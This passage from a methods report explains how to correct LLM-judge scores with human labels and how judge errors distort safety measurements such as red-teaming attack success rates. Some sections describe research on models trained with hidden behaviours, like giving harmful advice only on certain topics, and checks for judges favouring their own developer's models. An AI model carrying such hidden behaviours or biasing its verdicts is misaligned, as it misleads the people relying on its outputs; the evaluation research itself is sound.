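Rogan and Gladen's formula uses the labels only to estimate Se and Sp. It makes no direct use of the fact that people passed 60 of the 100 labelled answers, which is already a fair estimate of the true rate if the sample is random. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, starts from the judge's average and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled answers:

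θ = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σ (*f*(*x*ⱼ) − *y*ⱼ)

Here *f* is the judge's score and *y* is the human label. The first sum covers the *n* answers that only the judge scored, and the second covers the *m* answers that people labelled too. The 95% interval is

θ ± 1.96√(*s*²₍f−y₎/*m* + *s*²₍f₎/*n*)

where *s*²₍f−y₎ is the variance of the judge's errors and *s*²₍f₎ is the variance of its scores.

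If the judge passes 62% of the first assistant's 400 unlabelled answers, and passes 62 of the 100 labelled answers when people pass 60, its pass rate is 2 points too high and the estimate is 60%. For the second assistant, the judge passes 65 labelled answers and people pass 50, so the estimate is 65% minus 15 points, or 50%. Since the method doesn't need Se or Sp, it also works for scores. If the judge's average is 3.9 out of 5 and it scores labelled answers 0.3 higher than people do, the corrected average is 3.6.

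A poor judge can make this estimate noisier than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with that by adding a weight, λ:

θ = (human average) + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

The estimate equals the human average when λ = 0 and the original method's estimate when λ = 1. The best λ is higher when the judge's scores follow people's scores more closely. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

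Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods for yes-or-no verdicts. They proved that with large samples and randomly chosen labels, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction. The weighted version with the best λ has the smallest variance that any standard method can achieve with the same data. The gains are visible in the worked example:

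| Method, first assistant | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Raw judge | 62% ± 4.8 (centred on the wrong value) |
| 100 human labels alone | 60% ± 9.6 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 60% ± 11.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 60% ± 8.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.57 | 60% ± 7.4 |

The judge's contribution depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and people's. Arawjo gives a formula for how much each label is worth:

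gain = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − share of answers labelled))

For the first assistant, ρ² is 0.50, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores are as informative as about 166 human labels alone. For the second, on which the judge is less specific, ρ² is 0.27 and the equivalent number is about 128. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The paper's accompanying software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels.

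These savings are useful, but a small labelled set can still leave the result uncertain. With 100 labelled answers from each assistant, the estimated gap would be about 10 ± 11.4 points, which isn't enough to show that the first assistant is better. With 200 from each, it would be about 10 ± 8.5. Both figures treat the two assistants' results as independent. Having both answer the same questions could narrow the interval, since some questions are hard for both.

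### Reusing labels from other outputs

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the outputs under test. A team that updates its assistant every month will be tempted to reuse old labels instead.

Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan and Gladen's formula in this situation. The formula requires Se and Sp to be the same in the labelled and test sets, but the share of good answers can differ. Suppose the labels come from an older version of the first assistant that gave good answers 80% of the time. The judge passes 76% of those answers, so it appears to be 4 points too harsh. The judge passes 62% of the new version's answers, so prediction-powered inference would add 4 points and give 66%. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give the correct 60%.

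But Se and Sp may change too, because the new version might make subtler mistakes than the old one, as the second assistant did compared with the first. If the team estimates Se and Sp on the first assistant and applies them to the second, the second assistant's 65% becomes (0.65 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7 = 64%, while the first assistant's 62% becomes 60%. The correction increases the first assistant's false deficit from 3 points to 4.

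The same thing happened on a larger scale in Fiedler's biology test. Correcting both models' scores with labels from Qwen's answers increased Gemma's false deficit from 12.7 points to 33.0. Estimating Se and Sp separately for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful, because *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. Weighted prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which was just outside its interval of 5.9 to 23.7. With such a weak judge, λ is close to zero and the estimate comes almost entirely from the labels, so the error probably reflects which questions happened to be in the labelled third.

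Fiedler recommends comparing *J* between systems before sharing labels. A clear difference is a good reason not to share them, but sharing can still mislead when there isn't one. On mathematics questions, the judge's *J* values for the two models weren't clearly different, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the actual gap was within 0.3 points. The tenancy team should therefore label a random sample from each assistant, and a new one after a major update to the assistants or the judge.

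### Checking the comparison itself

Many studies compare prompts instead of systems, and a judge's errors can differ between prompts too. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, October 2026) examined this in a test of whether models give in to pressure. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Some follow-up prompts neutrally asked the model to reconsider, while others pushed it, for example by insisting that the film was real. An automatic scorer recorded whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. It used fixed rules and sent ambiguous responses to an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

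The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, and a second model, MiniMax M3, labelled many of the same responses. No people labelled any responses, so the study measures how far the automatic scorer departed from another model's labels, which may also contain errors.

The first check covered 288 responses, 48 from each of six prompt conditions. The automatic scorer matched Mistral on 92.4% of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of unsupported claims it caught, was 0.916. Most researchers would accept a scorer with these overall figures, which don't show that it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 acceptable responses (2.6%) in one condition and 7 of 21 (33.3%) in another. With so few responses per condition, the differences between false-positive rates weren't statistically significant, so this check suggested but couldn't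 establish that the rate depends on the condition.

The second check was more direct. It used responses from 300 model-question pairs under four follow-up prompts, and compared the differences between prompts that each set of labels gave. The figures are percentage-point differences in how often models made unsupported claims.

| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral Large 3 (95% interval) | MiniMax M3 |
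|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge, against a neutral prompt | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Also insisting that the thing exists, against a neutral prompt | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Also insisting that the thing exists, against telling the model to assume it does | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

In the first row, the automatic scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), which was most of the apparent effect. The other two effects kept their direction, and the third barely changed. The same scorer was therefore good enough for one comparison but misleading for another, and readers could not have told which from its overall F1 of 0.916.

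Crayton also applied Rogan and Gladen's correction to the second row, using the 48 responses per condition from the first check to estimate Se and Sp. The effect fell from +11.3 to +3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to be useful. Labelling the same cases under both prompts gave a much clearer result, but the four-prompt check took 2,400 ratings from the two models. A team with human raters would probably have to label fewer cases and accept a wider interval.

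The two raters disagreed on only 4.75% of responses, which is somewhat reassuring, and deciding whether a response makes claims about an invented film is easier than judging its quality. But two models can make the same mistake, and changing seven of Mistral's 600 labels in the first row would have erased the remaining 2.3-point effect. The study shows convincingly that pooled accuracy can hide a distorted comparison, though the exact size of the distortion is less certain without human labels.

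### What a correction can't repair

Every method here moves the judge's average towards the average that human raters would give. If the rubric measures the wrong thing, the correction only gives a more precise estimate of it. For example, if the team's rubric doesn't require answers to be true, raters who follow it will pass answers that contain invented deadlines, just as the judge does. The judge will look accurate and the correction will be small, but the corrected pass rate won't measure how many tenants get bad legal advice.

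The correction also treats the raters' labels as the truth, including any mistakes. Lee and colleagues assume that raters either agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements, so their interval doesn't include the uncertainty about borderline answers.

Correcting for judge error also can't make an unfair comparison fair. One of Crayton's follow-up prompts let models answer hypothetically, which changed what counted as a reasonable response. Comparing it with a prompt that applied pressure would mix two effects, so Crayton excluded that comparison even though the reference labels showed a clear difference.

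Some researchers try to remove a judge's bias without collecting any labels. A common approach for pairwise judging is to fit a model in which the chance that answer *a* beats answer *b* depends on

(θ*a* − θ*b*) + *c*(*x*a − *x*b)

where θ is an answer's quality, *x* is its length or level of elaboration, and *c* is the judge's bias towards longer answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the verdicts can't separate *c* from quality. Raising each answer's θ by some multiple of its length and lowering *c* by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. The judge may like long answers too much, or the long answers may really be better, and the verdicts would look the same. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The software still reports a value for *c*, but that value depends on an assumption that length and quality are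 unrelated. To test the assumption, a team needs some trusted labels. It can also have the judge compare short and long versions of the same content, which makes it possible to estimate the bias directly.

Finally, these methods correct averages, but they don't correct individual verdicts. The tenancy team may learn that about 40% of the first assistant's answers are bad, but not which ones. If it wants to remove bad answers before tenants see them, it needs a better judge or a person to read the answers.

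## What unchecked judges do to safety findings

Safety researchers usually report a rate. In red teaming, where testers try to get a model to produce harmful output, this is the attack success rate, the share of attempts an evaluator counts as successful. Other studies report how often a model refuses, lies or breaks a rule. An LLM judge often decides each case, and *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) notes that the judge's pass or fail verdict may determine whether a developer releases the model.

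Harmful behaviour is often rare, so small judge errors can greatly change the measured rate. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 2% of requests, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 3% of the harmless responses. The measured rate will be 4.7%, more than double the true one. If a new defence halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate will fall only to 3.9%, and the defence will seem to have removed less than a fifth of the harmful responses.

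### Eight evaluators on the same responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the evaluator matters by scoring the same responses with eight evaluators from published papers. The responses were to harmful requests and came from two old open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One evaluator searched for refusal phrases, three were trained safety classifiers, and four were prompts for GPT-4o. The first author also labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand, using a written guideline, and found 48 (4.6%) harmful.

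The published error counts for four of the evaluators imply these rates:

| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase search | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation comes closest to the annotator's rate of 4.6%, but the annotator had called only 13 of its 58 flagged responses harmful. It evaluates the response without the request, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so the rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

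The best evaluator was a GPT-4o prompt that stated its criteria and asked for a yes or no. Its kappa against the annotator was 0.81. Another GPT-4o prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 harmful ones, so the high overall agreement hid disagreement about the rare cases that mattered most.

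The choice of evaluator also affected which model looked safer. The annotator judged similar shares of responses harmful, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, a gap that arose mainly because it missed Llama 3's harmful responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.5% and 7.7%, and that gap came mostly from refusals it flagged as harmful. Of these two automated evaluators, only OpenAI Moderation showed a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple tests.

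One person's labels can be wrong, and Wan and colleagues treat them only as a reference point. The evaluators also agreed about the larger effects. The responses came from two kinds of attack, and all eight evaluators found one far more effective than the other, although their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

Some tests count a request as a success if any one of many responses is harmful, which makes false alarms even more likely. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that every extra response gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. The researchers recommend reading the flagged responses by hand, which is usually feasible when there are few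 of them.

### Where the definition of harm comes from

Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from natural language processing, machine learning and human-computer interaction venues. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to the evaluator. In 35 papers the evaluators included an LLM judge, and some of the judge prompts simply asked for a harm rating from 1 to 5.

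These definitions can differ a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it isn't true. The response does roughly what was asked but is unlikely to mislead anyone. An evaluator that checks only for refusals counts it as a successful attack, while one that checks whether the text could cause harm probably doesn't. Wan and colleagues' own guideline counts steps for weapons or hacking as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but counts fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly cause harm.

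Judges disagree most where the harm is less obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess GPT-4o mini's responses to requests about violence and similar harms, and to requests for help with automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges' safety verdicts were fairly similar for the first group. For the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other five judges, rated most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. That position is defensible, and some regulators might share it, but a researcher who used Haiku without reading its explanations could report that GPT-4o mini gives dangerous financial advice, when Haiku had rated the responses unsafe for giving any financial advice.

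A judge won't necessarily apply a definition given in its prompt. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges safety policies that departed from the usual ones, such as a policy under which even neutral information about a sensitive topic was unsafe. The judges mostly kept applying their default standard of what is unsafe. They were better at using new facts, and their average F1 score rose by 0.06 when the prompt explained slang and events too recent for them to know. A team with an unusual definition of harm, perhaps because it works in a country with different laws, therefore has more reason than most to compare the judge's ratings with those of people who know the local rules.

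Definitions of a successful attack have also become stricter. Beyer and colleagues welcome this trend and list StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark with its own judge, among the attempts to match human judgment more closely. Wan and colleagues cite Chu and colleagues (2025), who found that stricter criteria lowered the reported success rates of popular attacks. Older papers therefore probably overstated how often attacks produced anything harmful, and their rates aren't comparable with recent ones.

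### Rewording the judge's instructions

Even when researchers agree on a definition, they may word it differently. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt that all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Some versions called for a claim-by-claim check of each response, and others for one overall verdict. Some described the judge as an experienced safety evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each version to judge six models' responses to the same 400 requests.

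DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Most of the variation came from small differences in phrasing. DeepSeek's rate still differed by up to 20.1 percentage points between prompts with the same structure and kind of introduction.

Most of this instability came from copyright, which made up a quarter of the requests. Its harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category's rate moved by more than 5.4. People also disagree about how much paraphrasing of a protected text is acceptable, so it isn't surprising that wording matters there. The other categories' rates moved little in absolute terms but a lot relative to their size. The rate for chemical and biological harm, for example, averaged 5.5% and moved by 4.3 points.

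DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped ranks depending on the wording. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. The 12 prompts may not have been fully equivalent, since a "seasoned" specialist might reasonably be stricter than an "expert".

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether rewriting a safety policy without changing its meaning changes a judge's verdicts. The judges read records of AI agents at work and decided whether each agent had broken the policy. Three annotators certified that each rewritten policy meant the same as the original, and the researchers subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they reran an identical prompt. After that subtraction, rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts from four small, cheap judges. Moving a rule's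 exceptions to the start of the policy changed the most verdicts for three of the four. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, rewrites changed no more verdicts than identical reruns did.

They also replaced strict policies with lenient ones, which should change verdicts, and 32% to 71% of verdicts did change, nearly always from unsafe to safe. Alloula and colleagues changed definitions instead of strictness and found that judges ignored the new definitions. Both findings could hold if judges adjust how strict they are more readily than what they consider harmful.

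*Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim, 2026) changed the rubric more substantially. Each judge used three rubrics to score 520 responses from a financial safety dataset, which people had labelled safe or unsafe. The criteria were, respectively, whether the response carried out a specific harmful behaviour, whether it broke a stated policy, and whether it helped an attacker achieve a malicious financial goal.

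| Judge | Harmful behaviour | Policy violation | Financial harm | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.0% | 59.6% | 84.2% | 24.6 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 65.2% | 87.3% | 63.7% | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5% | 67.3% | 81.9% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 85.0% | 92.5% | 89.8% | 7.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 91.0% | 92.2% | 92.3% | 1.4 |

The middle columns show accuracy. The figures for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, imply that it would call about 52% of the responses unsafe under the first rubric, 81% under the second and 69% under the third. People called 60% of them unsafe. Under the policy rubric, the classifier was about as accurate as a judge that called everything unsafe.

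The three rubrics use different criteria, so even a judge that followed each one perfectly might not always match a single set of labels. But gpt-oss-20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored between 91% and 92% with all three, so the rubrics mostly lead to the same answer on these responses. The large ranges therefore mainly reflect weak judges. Lim and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter judge, first on fixed rubrics and then on a growing share of varied ones, and its accuracy changed by only 0.8 points.

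These studies raise the most concern about small classifiers and cheap judges, which are common in safety work because researchers have so many responses to score. A frontier judge with a clear policy may be much less sensitive to wording, but Sonnet 4.6, a strong model, still gave very different rates for copyright.

### Comparing results across papers

Even if each paper uses its own judge consistently, readers may not be able to compare results between papers. Beyer and colleagues note that some researchers train their own classifiers, some use published judges, some write prompts for general-purpose models, and some don't say how they scored the responses. They ran two popular judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on about 5.3 million responses. The attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, so an apparent improvement from one paper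 to the next could come entirely from a change of judge.

No single offset could correct these differences, because they varied with the attack and the model. A new defence can change how a model writes, so its responses may be unlike anything the judge was trained or tested on. Beyer and colleagues cite a case in which a judge raised more false alarms on models with one kind of defence than on undefended models, so the raw scores understated how well the defence worked.

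The style of a response can alone change a safety judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge*, a study of commonly used safety judges, found that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges and found that apologetic wording could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges weren't consistently more resistant, and combining several judges reduced the bias without removing it. Some models apologise much more than others, so this bias could easily affect a safety ranking.

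Beyer and colleagues also give reasons not to be too alarmed. Other areas of machine learning have progressed with flawed metrics, judges keep improving, and nobody has a practical alternative at this scale. They recommend reporting results from more than one judge, and having a person check about 100 responses whenever a paper introduces a new attack or defence.

### Studies that checked their judges

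Some safety researchers already check their judges against human labels. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used DeepSeek V3.2 as its judge, and an author labelled 624 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two other papers show how such a check can affect a paper's conclusions.

*SciIntBench* measures how often models refuse to help with research misconduct. Its main finding is that models refused 79.4% of the most overt requests but only 28.3% of the most covert ones. Three people independently judged a stratified sample of 1,000 responses. Agreement with the human consensus (kappa) was 0.857 for the main judge, GPT-5.5, and 0.868 for the second judge, Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing individual raters is fairer. Kappa ranged from 0.804 to 0.922 between a judge and a person, and from 0.852 to 0.894 between two people, so the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed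 with each other.

The researchers also tested for self-preference by comparing the two judges' verdicts on each company's models. GPT-5.5 gave OpenAI's models a refusal rate about one percentage point higher than Opus did, and the two judges barely differed on Anthropic's models. Any favouritism is therefore too small to affect the main finding.

GPT-5.5's labels differed from the human consensus 9.2% of the time overall. If that rate held for both the most overt and the most covert requests, and every error exaggerated the gap between them, the true gap would still be about 33 points instead of 51. Errors concentrated on the covert requests could distort the gap more. Those requests are plausibly the hardest to judge, because it is less clear whether a response helps with misconduct or gives ordinary help with a paper. Agreement within each type of request therefore matters more for this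 finding than the pooled kappa.

The judges in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* did less well when checked. The paper studies models that have picked up a hidden behaviour in training, such as giving harmful advice only on certain topics. It presents a small add-on, SAR, that makes such a model describe its own behaviour in plain language, and compares SAR with an earlier method, Introspection Adapters.

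One judge checks whether a description matches the true behaviour. A second sorts the descriptions that don't match, and labels one "hallucinated" if it confidently names a wrong behaviour. A third checks whether a matching description is broad, such as "I give false information", or only repeats examples from the training data. The "hallucinated" label therefore depends on two judges, and a mistake by either can make it wrong, so the researchers validated the final labels behind their headline figures instead of each separate decision.

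Four people and two AI models rated a sample of descriptions without seeing the judges' verdicts or which method had produced each one. The researchers used these ratings to correct the published results, much as a team would correct a pass rate.

| Judge's task | Descriptions checked | Kappa with raters' majority | Result from the judge | Result from the raters' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the true behaviour | 173 | 0.53 | SAR ahead on 4 of 7 behaviours | SAR ahead on 5 of 7 |
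| Find hallucinated behaviours | 97 | 0.38 | Earlier method hallucinates 2.0 times as often | 1.3 to 1.7 times as often |
| Separate broad from narrow | 69 | 0.15 | 420 of 500 SAR descriptions broad, for one behaviour | About 110 to 150 of 500 |

The comparison between the two methods mostly held, but the effects were smaller. Every group of raters found that SAR hallucinated less, by somewhere between 20% and 40%. The paper still says SAR "roughly halves" the rate, which is generous, although it gives the corrected range beside the claim. The count of broad descriptions fell by about two-thirds or more, but SAR still did better on that behaviour because the earlier method had produced none.

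The raters were also imperfect. On the first task, kappa with the judge was 0.61 for the paper's first author but 0.31 for the majority vote of the three volunteers. Still, the author and the two AI raters agreed more closely with each other than any of them did with the judge, so the judge was probably making consistent mistakes. It accepted matches too readily, and people rejected about a third of those it had accepted.

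That generosity affects the other results too. The corrected hallucination rates cover only descriptions that the first judge rejected, so they omit any wrong description it accepted. The paper's main measure of success counts a prompt as a hit if any of five descriptions matches. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong descriptions and its errors are independent, five wrong descriptions have a 41% chance of producing a hit. The researchers corrected the match rates for single descriptions but not this measure, on which SAR averaged 0.66 and the earlier method 0.39. Both figures are probably too high, and the raters' labels don't show by how much.

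## Deciding how much checking is enough and reporting it

How much checking a judge needs depends on how people will use its scores and how hard a mistake would be to undo. Three people each labelled 1,000 responses to check the judges in *SciIntBench*. At three minutes a response, that would take 150 hours in total, which is reasonable for a published benchmark but not for choosing between two drafts of a prompt.

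### Matching the checks to the use

The table gives rough costs for the tenancy team. A label is one person's verdict on one answer.

| Use of the scores | Human labels | Judge calls | What the team can skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look during development | 30, all from one person | About 100 | A second rater, agreement statistics, corrected scores |
| Published comparison of two assistants | 800 (two people, 200 answers from each assistant) | About 1,200 | A second judge model, separate checks on subgroups the paper draws no conclusions about |
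| Decision to release one assistant | 1,300 (two people, 650 answers) | About 15,000 | Scores for qualities that don't affect the decision, such as tone |

During development, one person labels 30 answers before seeing the judge's verdicts. A judge that is wrong about one answer in five has only a 0.1% chance of getting all 30 right, but one that is wrong about one in twenty has a 21% chance. The check therefore catches bad judges but can miss mediocre ones, which is fine while a mistake means only an afternoon's rework. The team uses its other judge calls to rerun the 30 answers and to test the judge on answers with planted errors. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a template for documenting LLM judges, recommends mixing random cases with hard ones. It also suggests designing tests around unacceptable behaviour, which is often easier to describe than good behaviour. The team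 shouldn't publish scores from this stage.

A published comparison needs labels from every system, because a judge can be more lenient towards one of them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to plan the number. Let *n*\* be the number of labels the team would need without a judge, *N* the number of outputs the judge scores, and *R*² the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. Kim's variance formula then gives the number of human labels as

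*n* = (1 − *R*²) ÷ (1/*n*\* − *R*²/*N*)

If *n*\* is 200 and *R*² is 0.7, the team needs 65 labels when the judge scores 2,000 outputs and about 92 when it scores 400. More judge scores cannot reduce the number of labels below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here. The team has to estimate *R*² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, it will collect too few labels. If the true value is 0.5, those 65 labels and 2,000 scores give only as much precision as about 126 labels alone. Kim also tried collecting more labels where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly, but this saved at most 13%, so an equal split is usually good enough.

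The tenancy team's judge is weaker than the one in Kim's example. With 200 labels and 500 scored answers for each assistant, the team would detect a true 15-point gap about 90% of the time, but a 10-point gap only about 63% of the time. To detect a 10-point gap 80% of the time, it would need about 340 labels for each assistant, or about 260 if the judge scored 2,000 answers from each. The team should also rerun the judge on 100 answers. The five checks that Norman and colleagues recommend belong at this level too.

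If the main result combines several judge decisions, people should label the final outcome, as raters did for *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. If three decisions are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. If the result depends on a subgroup, that subgroup needs its own labels. The 1,000 responses in *SciIntBench* included 200 for each of five ways of wording the requests. People agreed least with each other and with the judges on the most covert requests, which the benchmark's main finding depends on.

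Having a second expert label only part of the sample can also work. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of them. That took 420 labels instead of the 640 needed for both to label every response, and it still gave an estimate of how well people agree.

A team deciding whether to release an assistant needs to know how many harmful answers the judge missed. Suppose the team will release it only if fewer than 1% of answers could do serious harm, such as by telling a tenant to stop paying rent. The judge scores 5,000 answers three times each, and the team flags any answer that fails at least once. People read all 50 flagged answers and find 20 harmful ones, or 0.4% of the total. They also read 600 randomly chosen answers that the judge passed and find no harmful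 ones. When a random sample of *n* answers contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, here 0.5%. The overall rate of harmful answers is therefore probably below 0.9%.

The raters mostly read answers the judge passed, because reading only the flagged answers can't show that harm is rare. They need enough expertise to recognise the harm, and the team should repeat the check after a major update to the assistant or the judge.

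### Where the thresholds come from

Caban proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha that rise with the consequences of a mistake:

- 0.67 for exploratory evaluation of what a system can do
- 0.70 for scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk
- 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a system meets the conditions for deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting

The lowest figure, 0.667, comes from Krippendorff's 2004 textbook on content analysis, a method in which people sort texts into categories. Krippendorff treated it as the floor for tentative conclusions and 0.800 as the level for reliable ones. Caban presents the 0.70 and 0.80 levels as proposals. None of the three figures is based on evidence about how often AI evaluations go wrong below it.

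Many researchers use labels that Landis and Koch published in 1977, under which a kappa above 0.41 is "moderate" and one above 0.61 is "substantial". Caban points out that these labels were meant for human raters in behavioural science and that there is no special reason to apply them to LLM judges.

A judge can miss every threshold and still do about as well as a person. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, kappa on what happened to the disputed claim was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. When human agreement is low, Caban recommends defining the quality better instead of lowering the threshold, and gives the example of three psychiatrists whose ratings of models' responses on mental health had an alpha of −0.203, worse than chance. That advice is right for a release decision, but noisy labels can still be useful for comparing averages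 over thousands of responses if the noise doesn't favour one system.

In Caban, four coders judged whether papers used agreement statistics properly. Their alpha was 0.536, below Caban's own minimum. Caban still published the estimate with its range across coders, which was more informative than leaving it out.

A judge can also pass a threshold and still be wrong. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vague questions put to models that can read images, reports an alpha of 0.867 among four LLM judges and notes that this exceeds the conventional threshold of 0.80. The four judges came from only two companies, so they may well make the same mistakes. The sample was also spread evenly across the range of scores, which can raise alpha above what an ordinary mix of responses would give.

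Caban warns that meeting the thresholds could become a formality, and Chehbouni and colleagues write that what counts as good enough depends on the task. A team can use its labels, rather than a cut-off, to work out whether the errors it found are large enough to change its decision.

### A production system with too many false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, adjusted its judges for one narrow use. The judges flag responses for analysts, who decide whether the product needs changing, while a separate system sends teachers urgent alerts. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of use and didn't confirm 94% of them, which suggests that most of the flags were false alarms. In one incident, a provider's update to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from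 97% to 11% in a day, although nothing was wrong with the responses.

The team made three changes. It ran the same judge up to five times on a response and flagged the response only if every run failed it. It chose a judge model separately for each of 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure. It also rewrote rubrics so that only clear, serious failures counted. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that the team confirmed as real failures rose from 0.6% (24 flags) to 48.9% (43 flags). The judges still caught all 570 cases that the team had built to contain obvious failures.

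The team's records suggest that most of the improvement came from the new rubrics rather than from repeating the judge. In an early test on three evaluators, with the rubrics unchanged, going from one run to three cut the flags by about 40%. If a judge raised false alarms on 10% of responses and its runs were independent, three runs would have cut those false alarms by 99%, so most of the mistakes evidently recurred from run to run. Five of the 21 evaluators ended up with a single run.

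The study shows that analysts now have a far shorter queue, that about half of it is worth reading, and that the judges still catch obvious failures. It doesn't show what share of the passed responses should have failed, because people checked the flags but the team didn't validate the judges against human labels. The set of obvious failures can't be used to estimate that share, because the team left borderline cases out of it. Requiring every run to agree could make the judges miss many borderline failures. If each run has a 70% chance of catching one and the runs are independent, all five will catch it only 17% of the time.

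Another reason for caution is that 30 of the 43 confirmed failures were malformed or cut-off responses, so there is little evidence about subtler problems such as flattery or bias. The team also adjusted its judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure the improvement, so the judges may do worse on new cases. Five further evaluators, which checked whether responses followed instructions, aren't among the 21 and still flagged between 2% and 21% of cases.

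Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say the unanimous rule wouldn't suit front-line moderation. The rule is a sensible trade-off for an internal queue. But the typical evaluator's new flag rate of 0.04% isn't the product's failure rate. To estimate that, people could read a random sample of passed responses. If they found no failures in 300, the failure rate among passed responses would probably be below 1%, which could still mean thousands of bad responses a month.

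### What two checklists leave out

Yang and colleagues and the multilingual review both offer checklists for researchers that include comparing the judge with human judgments and considering other metrics. Yang and colleagues' checklist calls for a comparison for each criterion, and the multilingual review's calls for one for each language.

Yang and colleagues also ask researchers to name the quality each metric measures, and to rely mainly on human experts for sensitive criteria or those on which the judge does poorly. They don't ask for confidence intervals or a description of the human raters. The multilingual review recommends reporting both, including the raters' language skills, pay and conflicts of interest, along with results from more than one judge. But it doesn't recommend defining the quality being measured or checking each criterion separately.

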